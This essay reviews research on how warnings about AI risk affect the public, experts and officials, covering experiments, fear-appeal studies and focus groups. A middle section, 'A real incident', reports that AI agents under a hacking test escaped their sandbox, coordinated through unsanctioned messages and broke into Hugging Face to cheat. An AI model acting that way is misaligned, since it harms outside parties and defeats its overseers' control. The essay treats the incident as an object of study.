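*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence on whether they worried more about loss of control was inconclusive. The sample was small, and the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change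 harder to detect. In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, only some of which described it in human terms. The human terms made little difference to readers' views, so what a text claims about AI may matter more than whether it says that AI "thinks".

Even a very blunt warning doesn't repel everyone. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard and then answered objections from a moderator. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 51 percent to 57 percent. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject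 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The test favored Soares, since people who choose to attend such a talk are unusually open to its message, and he helped write the study. The results still suggest that newcomers can hear a warning that "everyone dies" without dismissing it.

A more demanding test of warnings about everyday harm produced mixed results. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none, in the autumn of 2024. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. A statement warning of lost jobs and worse working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points.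 But it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, and when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups.

In the same experiment, about 43 percent of people across all groups said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 percent did. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests why worry about work might not lead to political action.

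It can also be hard to make people worry about losing work to AI. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which some people read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation were "stubborn". People may be easier to convince now that they have seen what AI can do.

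### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Critics of doomsday talk argue that warnings about extinction make people care less about bias, misinformation and job losses. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about catastrophic risks. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

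The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make present harms seem less important. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. The best evidence for the critics comes from the second experiment, in which people who read about catastrophe thought present harms would have less impact, by 0.42 of a point on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and the effect did not appear in a third, larger experiment.

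So the critics seem to be wrong about the public, or at least about its immediate reaction. But many of them worry more about governments, journalists and funders. A survey respondent can worry about extinction without worrying any less about biased algorithms, but a parliament has limited time for debate and a foundation has limited money. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test whether catastrophe crowds out other subjects among these groups.

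Their participants consistently thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, which fits the message test. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, as roughly equal to that of present harms. They probably didn't picture the catastrophe at all, since very few people can believe that losing humanity's future is about as bad as more misinformation.

### A real incident

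Engagious, an American research company, ran into the same difficulty in 2026. It played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment and then discussed what they had heard. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the two rounds, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

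In the July round, the script told listeners to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, the company replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Most listeners hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing the catastrophic risks as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

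The incident is real. OpenAI first disclosed its role on 21 July in a statement that it updated twice the following week (OpenAI, 2026). The company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards, and the test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it.

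In August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It explains that AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" because the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

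A speaker who uses this story should make clear that the models were taking a hacking test, so they had been asked to hack, though not to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted to hurt people or seize power. Engagious also says that the model engaged in "deception", but OpenAI's account more clearly supports saying that the agents cheated and communicated without permission. Even told carefully, the story is alarming, and listeners can picture a company trying and failing to contain its AI.

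The order of topics in the August script was:

1. Problems people already notice: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Specific remedies: tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", stricter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

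This sequence combines the two approaches. Talking about present harms earns the speaker some trust, and the incident connects those harms to catastrophe. By the end, conservatives reluctantly accepted regulation, but they preferred the specific remedies to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men made the familiar objection that American regulation wouldn't bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so they didn't necessarily want a race, and a speaker who offers only domestic rules doesn't address their objection. But there may have been only a handful of these men.

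Focus groups are useful for learning how people talk and what they object to, but they are a poor way to measure persuasion because participants hear one another's reactions, a moderator guides the discussion, and a few talkative people can change its direction. Engagious had no control group and doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed more than one thing between rounds. In the August script, it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one about dehumanisation, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes might have helped. The company also reports no test of a different order, so listeners might have reacted just as strongly if the script had opened with Hugging Face.

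The timing may have mattered too. On 29 July, the last day of the first round, Fortune (2026) reported that details of the incident were still coming out in pieces. In August the story was still new to most listeners. People may be less shocked by an incident that everyone has already heard of and that had no obvious effect on their lives. The groups' responses are a useful starting point for a message experiment that compares the incident with the executives' warnings.

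### Does worry about jobs build support for slowing down?

Someone can be terrified of losing their job to AI and have no opinion about the race to superintelligence. The most natural responses to job losses are new jobs, retraining and money, and a government can provide all of these without slowing the race.

Concern about jobs can evidently beat an appeal to win the AI race. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests which messages help Democrats, asked 6,594 Americans to choose between two priorities (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). Fifty-eight percent preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited what tech companies could earn. Twenty percent preferred incentives for companies to keep innovating so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if that eliminated jobs.

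But the measures people wanted had little to do with slowing AI development. When asked how the government should protect workers, 54 percent chose creating well-paid jobs and 17 percent chose direct payments. To fund this, 49 percent chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. Such a tax might discourage some investment, but it would also give the government a share of AI profits and therefore a reason to want the companies to keep growing. The sample advertisement in the slides promises a new job, health care and secure housing, and doesn't mention the speed of AI development.

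That advertisement also shows that talk of everyday harm isn't necessarily honest. It claims that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the figure "has no credible empirical basis". The script gives no source for the projection, and a speaker who repeats it will have trouble asking an audience to trust them about superintelligence later.

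Some evidence suggests that a threat to people's jobs can affect their views on restricting technology. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of AI performing the main task in their own occupations. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In Battiston and colleagues' own experiment, by contrast, the job-loss statement raised support for regulation by about as much as the optimistic and balanced statements did. Seeing a machine do your own work may affect people more than hearing a politician talk about the economy. However, an automation tax falls on companies that use AI, and it might barely affect a laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

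People can worry about AI's effect on work without being pessimistic about AI as a whole. YouGov (2026) found in May that young adults were more likely than older Americans both to fear that AI would replace jobs they depend on and to expect its economic gains to benefit everyone.

Trippenbach and colleagues are aware of the problem and hope for a "spillover", in which anger about a specific harm leads to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A scandal about chatbots and children, for example, might lead to mandatory tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how worries about dirty air, lost wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that it might not happen, because politicians could settle for age limits on chatbots or companies could dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

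Even if the spillover happens, it may miss the most dangerous systems. The main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law requiring tests before release wouldn't have covered it. Audits of companies' internal work or a duty to report incidents might have, but a parent angry about a chatbot has no particular reason to ask for either.

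Harm to children may nevertheless be a better starting point than job losses for explaining the race. AI could eliminate jobs even if it were perfectly safe and developed without haste, so job losses don't illustrate the argument that competition makes companies careless. A company that rushes out a chatbot before checking how it treats a distressed teenager would illustrate it well. The speaker could then explain that the same pressure applies to far more capable systems. A message experiment could test fairly cheaply whether listeners would follow that step, and then support slowing every company down instead of only fixing the chatbot.

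## How much do the argument, the emotion and the speaker matter?

After deciding which danger to talk about, a campaigner still has to choose an argument, a tone and a speaker. Researchers know most about tone. Frightening messages influence people on average, and are about twice as effective when they include a claim that the proposed remedy works. The choice of argument seems to matter little when people read only a short text. Hardly anyone has tested the choice of speaker, although company leaders who warn about an AI race while competing in it have an obvious credibility problem.

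### Which argument?

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in what it called a "casual little survey". *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four rounds, the largest of which had 500 participants. People first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. One of the eleven was a control, which the pollsters introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

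The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points in the main round. Twenty percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest kept them the same. If the people who changed their estimates had moved up or down at random, a gap that large between the two groups would appear around 6 or 7 percent of the time.

How compelling people find an argument may be a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. The music argument ranked third for being compelling but third from last for raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. This casts doubt on the message test in which jobs beat extinction, because it measured only what people found compelling. But choosing between four messages may be easier than rating one, so the message test may not have the same problem.

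In the first, much smaller round, the pollsters had listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the pollsters dropped the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. They compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, but a three-to-one split is unlikely to be luck. Most experiments on AI messages show people only one side, so a campaigner whose opponents can reply should expect smaller effects than those experiments suggest.

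The arguments that raised estimates most were about normal human processes getting out of control, such as change happening too fast or AI producing catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent, such as a second intelligent species, came next. "Multiagent dynamics", the argument that competition can produce results nobody wants, is the closest of the eleven to the race argument, and it was among the least effective.

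The race is also a human process getting out of hand, so the ranking may not be as bad for people explaining the race as it looks. People may respond to a picture of companies losing control of their own competition and not to an abstract account of incentives. The polls can't confirm this. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round, so a typical one would have moved nine people up and seven down, and a few different answers could have reordered the list. People's answers also depended heavily on whether they used a slider, a text box or buttons. The ranking is too weak a reason to stop talking about competition, but it does justify testing a concrete story of the race against an abstract one.

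### Answering objections in person

Objections weakened the case less at Nate Soares's Harvard talk, where he could answer them. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, including some he had gathered from colleagues beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. One objection was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The average estimate of the risk still rose by about six points, and Kestin and Soares report that 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers raised them.

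Newcomers moved most:

| How much people had already heard about the risk | Number of people | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | -4 points |

These groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the differences emerged during it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the objections. That is possible, but the fall comes from two people.

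An hour of conversation may persuade people more than a paragraph of text, but comparing the newcomers' 12 points with the 1.3 points in the polls can't establish that. The audience was self-selected, Soares co-wrote the study, and respondents were told to assume that companies would continue largely unimpeded. Answers came in bands, so a small change of mind could count as 20 points. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 40 answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced.

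Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But they had heard one author defend one position for an hour, and their new confidence might not last if they later heard a well-prepared opponent.

### Fear and a remedy

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. Their best-known theory, the extended parallel process model, says that people who hear a warning make two judgements. One is how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. The other is whether they can do anything about it, which depends on whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy).

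When a threat seems real, people try to control the danger if the remedy also seems real. If it doesn't, they try to control their fear instead and may deny or avoid the message, as *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) explains. For example, a smoker who thinks quitting is hopeless may stop reading leaflets about the dangers of smoking.

The short version of the race argument looks badly designed by this standard. It combines an enormous threat with the claim that whoever slows down loses, which nearly implies that slowing down, the obvious remedy, fails.

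The evidence supports a weaker version of the theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. That puts the average person who saw one ahead of about 61 percent of those who saw a milder message or none. The effect was stronger when messages said that the remedy worked or that people could carry it out, but messages without such statements didn't backfire on average.

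According to the table in *Appealing to Fear*, Wong and Cappella found in 2009 that making an antismoking message more frightening had almost no effect on people's intentions when the message offered weak reassurance about quitting (-0.01). With strong reassurance, the effect was 0.81.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested three predictions about when mentioning death should make a message stronger or weaker, and the data supported none of them. This is weak evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction fail because people can't bear to think about death. But most of these messages were about the reader's own death from something like smoking or drunk driving, and people can picture their own death more easily than the death of everyone.

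Telling people that the remedy works seems to matter more than telling them they are capable of it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later analysis of 158 comparisons, found an average effect of 0.35 for frightening messages that said the recommended action worked and 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it did. Telling people that they were able to act made no clear difference (0.29 with this statement, 0.31 without). This part of the evidence is weaker because most studies that deliberately varied the reassurance changed both kinds together.

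If the same holds for AI, telling people "you can make a difference" is less useful than giving them a believable account of how a slowdown would work. The account would have to explain how inspectors could check an agreement, or why a law that binds every American company wouldn't let the least careful one take the lead.

But 80 percent of the messages in that analysis were about health. The average effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer and only 0.06 for those about the environment or society. The second figure comes from only 11 comparisons, but those topics most resemble AI. A woman who fears cancer can book a screening and get most of the benefit herself, while a voter who fears the AI race can only ask a politician to act, and the politician then has to deal with companies and perhaps with China. An argument that the remedy works is probably more necessary for AI than for cancer,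 and much harder to make.

A warning can also unintentionally reduce people's confidence in a remedy. In the study by Hou and colleagues, articles on catastrophic risks lowered readers' confidence in safety testing, even though one of the articles called for "immediate, proactive measures". The readers may have been right to doubt safety testing, but a campaigner who frightens people might then find it harder to win their support for making it mandatory.

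Some researchers reject frightening messages altogether. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports their argument that such messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Supporters point to the messages' positive average effect. Both sides could be partly right, since the average effect can be positive even if many people stop listening.

### Fear against hope

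An experiment on AI risk fits the theory fairly well. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted the results online under that name, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that powerful AI might cause a catastrophe by being misused or escaping control. One covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

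The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers called the risk to humanity's existence extremely high, compared with 2 percent of people who read no article, and its readers were a third as likely to call the risk extremely low. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one did best, though not by enough to rule out chance. Its readers were more supportive because they trusted the article more and were more likely to believe that regulation would work, not because they felt hopeful. People who felt afraid were also more likely to support regulation, so the ideal message might be frightening and credible, with a remedy that readers believe will work.

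The frightening article was the most effective at building support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support the pause. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that experts are making progress has less reason to want a pause. A campaigner who wants both new rules and a slower race may therefore need a different tone for each.

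The experiment used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results, as a reader pointed out. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm predictions.

### Who should deliver the warning?

Researchers have rarely attributed the same statement about AI to different speakers and compared the effects. In the summer's focus groups, conservatives were unmoved when they heard that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of catastrophe. In the arms-race experiment published in 2019, only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. But the articles also differed in other ways, so Musk may not have been the reason.

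An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments that AI Impacts tested. One likely reason, which has little to do with trust, is that the experts' estimate was lower than many participants' own. The argument said that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but participants had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. A reader of the results suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number. If so, a speaker who quotes a 5 percent risk to alarm an audience may reassure it instead.

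The large experiment on job-loss messages used invented political statements, but it compared only their content, so it doesn't show whether a scientist would have been more persuasive than a politician. Researchers have studied the influence of friends and colleagues even less. In Johanna's study, people who read either the frightening or the hopeful articles were slightly more likely than people who read nothing to say they would start a conversation about AI risk, but nobody checked whether they did or whether their friends listened.

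Health research weakly suggests that a speaker's credibility matters. *Appealing to Fear* lists in its table a 2012 study that encouraged women to get a health check. A frightening message had an effect of 0.25 when it came from a highly credible source and 0.06 when it came from a less credible one. Each comparison included 134 women, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Warning about a race while running in it

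Company leaders know more than almost anyone about unreleased AI, but they also profit from building it. When Anthropic and OpenAI warned about AI safety in September 2026, reporters immediately asked "What do they have to gain" (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

Anthropic is the clearest example of this problem, because concern about safety is central to its reputation. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published in October 2025, Amodei (2025) promised both to advance American leadership in powerful AI and to speak honestly about its risks. A year later, the company warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close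 of its first day of trading.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public attack on Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit also accused Anthropic of dropping its promise to pause and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

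The signers were an unusual mixture, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, Soares, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute wants tighter control of AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. An audience may well pay attention when such different people agree. But they agreed about Anthropic, and Verdon's signature doesn't mean he wants anyone to slow down.

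Anthropic replies that it is creating a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can be careful and still succeed. It also says it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

A listener can explain Anthropic's behaviour in several ways. The company may not believe its own warnings and may be using them to make its product sound powerful. It may believe them and be reckless. Or it may believe them and think that stopping alone would only leave the race to less careful companies, as the race argument predicts. The warnings are consistent with all three explanations. Anthropic's choices are better evidence when acting on the warnings would hurt its business, but those choices have been mixed.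 In February it gave up its promise to pause, and later in the year it delayed training its next model.

Even someone who accepts every charge in the statement might worry about how it describes the problem. Its introduction says that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing, but the part people signed is about one company's hypocrisy. Like the stories of the Ford Pinto and the Boeing crashes, it encourages readers to conclude that the answer is to punish one company. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google and xAI would still be competing. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had himself classed the AI race as a structural cause of risk. The statement's defenders could fairly answer that it was meant to stop investors and the public from trusting a misleading brand, and that a company which makes the race look responsible helps keep the race going.

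People who have left these companies may be more believable. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, at a protest where more than 100 people demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Coxon has inside knowledge and gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. Researchers could easily test whether that persuades people who don't already agree by showing several groups the same paragraph, attributed to Amodei, a researcher who resigned, a university scientist or a neighbour.

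### How long do the effects last?

Nearly all these results reflect people's views within minutes of hearing a message. AI Impacts, Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues all asked their final questions in the same session, and Johanna asked hers after people had read the articles. Most of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected took their measurements less than a day after the message.

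A few health studies measured effects after a longer delay, with mixed results. In the 1980s, Dutch researchers gave women a frightening message about breast cancer, which still had an effect of 0.24 on their behaviour more than two weeks later. A 1995 study of young people and safer sex found an effect of -0.32 after a similar delay, but it had only 122 participants, so the reversal may not have been real. For AI, the best follow-up is still the experiment on job losses, in which the effect had disappeared a couple of months later.

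Frightening messages also seem to change attitudes more than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a version without the fear.

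Real campaigns repeat their messages, which might make the effects last but might also wear people out. The table in *Appealing to Fear* includes a small 1977 study of women who received dietary advice, in which a frightening message made them less likely to follow the advice. The effect was -0.99 for women who heard the message once and -1.23 for those who heard it several times. We can't infer from a few dozen dieters how voters would react to repeated warnings about superintelligence, but the result is a reason not to assume that repetition helps.

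## What do AI researchers and officials know about these risks, and what changes their minds?

Many AI researchers know little about the arguments that AI might escape human control, even though most think their field should worry about catastrophe. Officials are often worried too, and many say they know too little to make decisions about AI. Nobody has yet found a short text that reliably changes experts' minds. New AI abilities have changed some experts' forecasts, but most forecasts have moved only a little.

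### Technical skill and knowledge of the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to rate how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable agents with very different goals to pursue the same few intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Anyone who explains loss of control relies on this idea, even if they don't name it.

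Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The same was true of 58 percent for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33 percent for the alignment problem. The paper also says that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this contradicts its other figures, in which 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well and roughly another 16 percent knew a little about it.

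Some of this ignorance comes from ordinary specialisation. About four in ten respondents knew just as little about empirical risk minimisation, a standard topic in machine-learning theory. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea.

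Seventy-seven or 78 percent (the paper gives both figures) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone could agree with that while putting the risk at one in a thousand, so it would be misleading to shorten the result to "nearly 80 percent of experts fear a catastrophe". Forty-three percent said catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

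Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together, and grouped them into two world views. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want developers to be more cautious.

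Someone who sees AI as a tool can accept that competition makes companies careless and still not fear a catastrophe, because they think a badly made tool can be unplugged. To convince them that the race is dangerous, a speaker would first have to explain why switching the AI off might not work. But the two world views are tendencies rather than separate camps. Field counted beliefs as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

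### Does learning the arguments make experts worry?

The experts who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

That may be true, but the survey can't show it. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. People who find the first few arguments weak will probably stop reading before they reach the obscure terms. People with jobs in AI safety also learn the vocabulary at work and have worried colleagues. At most about ten of the respondents had such jobs, but their answers were so different from everyone else's that they could account for much of the link. Only 10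 percent of the people Field invited took part, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

Field also ran an experiment that could have shown whether reading changes minds. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were:

- "Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarises fears about alignment.
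- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's older warning, which is mostly about other technologies.
- An excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen for its vivid scenario set in the near future.
- A *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Readers rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the *Situational Awareness* excerpt produced much the same response as the news article. Field thinks this may reflect firmly held worldviews.

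A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Eighty-seven people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. A test of that size would probably miss a shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is the effect catastrophic headlines had in Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments. The result makes dramatic changes of mind unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

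In their comments, several readers objected to forecasts that extend a trend line. One wrote that talk of huge improvements "in X-years" reminded them of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that computers would match human intelligence once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Another was annoyed that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it. Evidently, people with technical training can still respond to a warning by wanting to race.

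In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments and asking for their views. According to Field, who drew the survey's nine statements from 42 of those interviews, the researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. This fits the good reception for Russell. But experts can like a text without being persuaded by it, and none of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied raised their estimates of the risk.

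### What experts say about competition

Large surveys of AI researchers have usually asked about the danger of AI in general, not about competition. The best known, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reports that 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave it less than 10 percent.

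For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the 24 risks, which is close to the race argument, was that companies or states would rush to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

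The experts rated this risk 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest rating. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. If both made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the figure fell to 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study.

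That drop is less encouraging than it sounds, because the experts were estimating how much such efforts would help, not how likely anyone was to make them. According to the race argument, competition keeps companies and governments from making those efforts.

Competition also seems to worry experts less when they aren't asked about it directly. When all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, competition wasn't among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 percent. Even specialists may find a structural cause less memorable than the harm it leads to. The difference could also come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about.

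A "catastrophe" in this study could mean either more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public, and successful forecasters known as superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much stricter definition, asking about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly and 0.08 percent if it progressed slowly. By 2100, the figures were 10 and 2 percent. Because the questions differ, a speaker who quotes 16.6 percent to one audience and 1 percent to another could be describing two groups of experts who roughly agree.

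Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, which is also a central claim of the race argument. But the forecasts don't isolate the effect of speed, because the rapid scenario also has more powerful AI. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans.

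Experts also expect both more benefit and more harm from AI than the public does. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 35 percent for the public. Yet 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An expert audience may therefore accept that AI is likely to cause serious harm and still want to build it.

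Experts aren't always more worried than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which American voters thought large-scale risks were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. The results seem to depend on which risks researchers ask about and whom they count as an expert.

Many of the experts also have something to gain. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent. Thirty-one percent of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4 percent of the public, though the sample was small and came partly from mailing lists and social media. Loakman and Lin point out that easier access to data could help practitioners' careers. The same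 conflict of interest could affect what practitioners think about slowing AI down.

### What officials know

In the local officials' survey, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to 74 percent in 2023. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but Republicans moved towards majority support. ChatGPT is an obvious explanation for the rise, though the survey can't separate its effect from that of the news coverage that followed. Fifty-two percent of the officials felt inadequately informed about AI. Many answered "don't know" when asked about AI's effects on conflict and war between great powers, so the military side of the race argument was unfamiliar to many of them.

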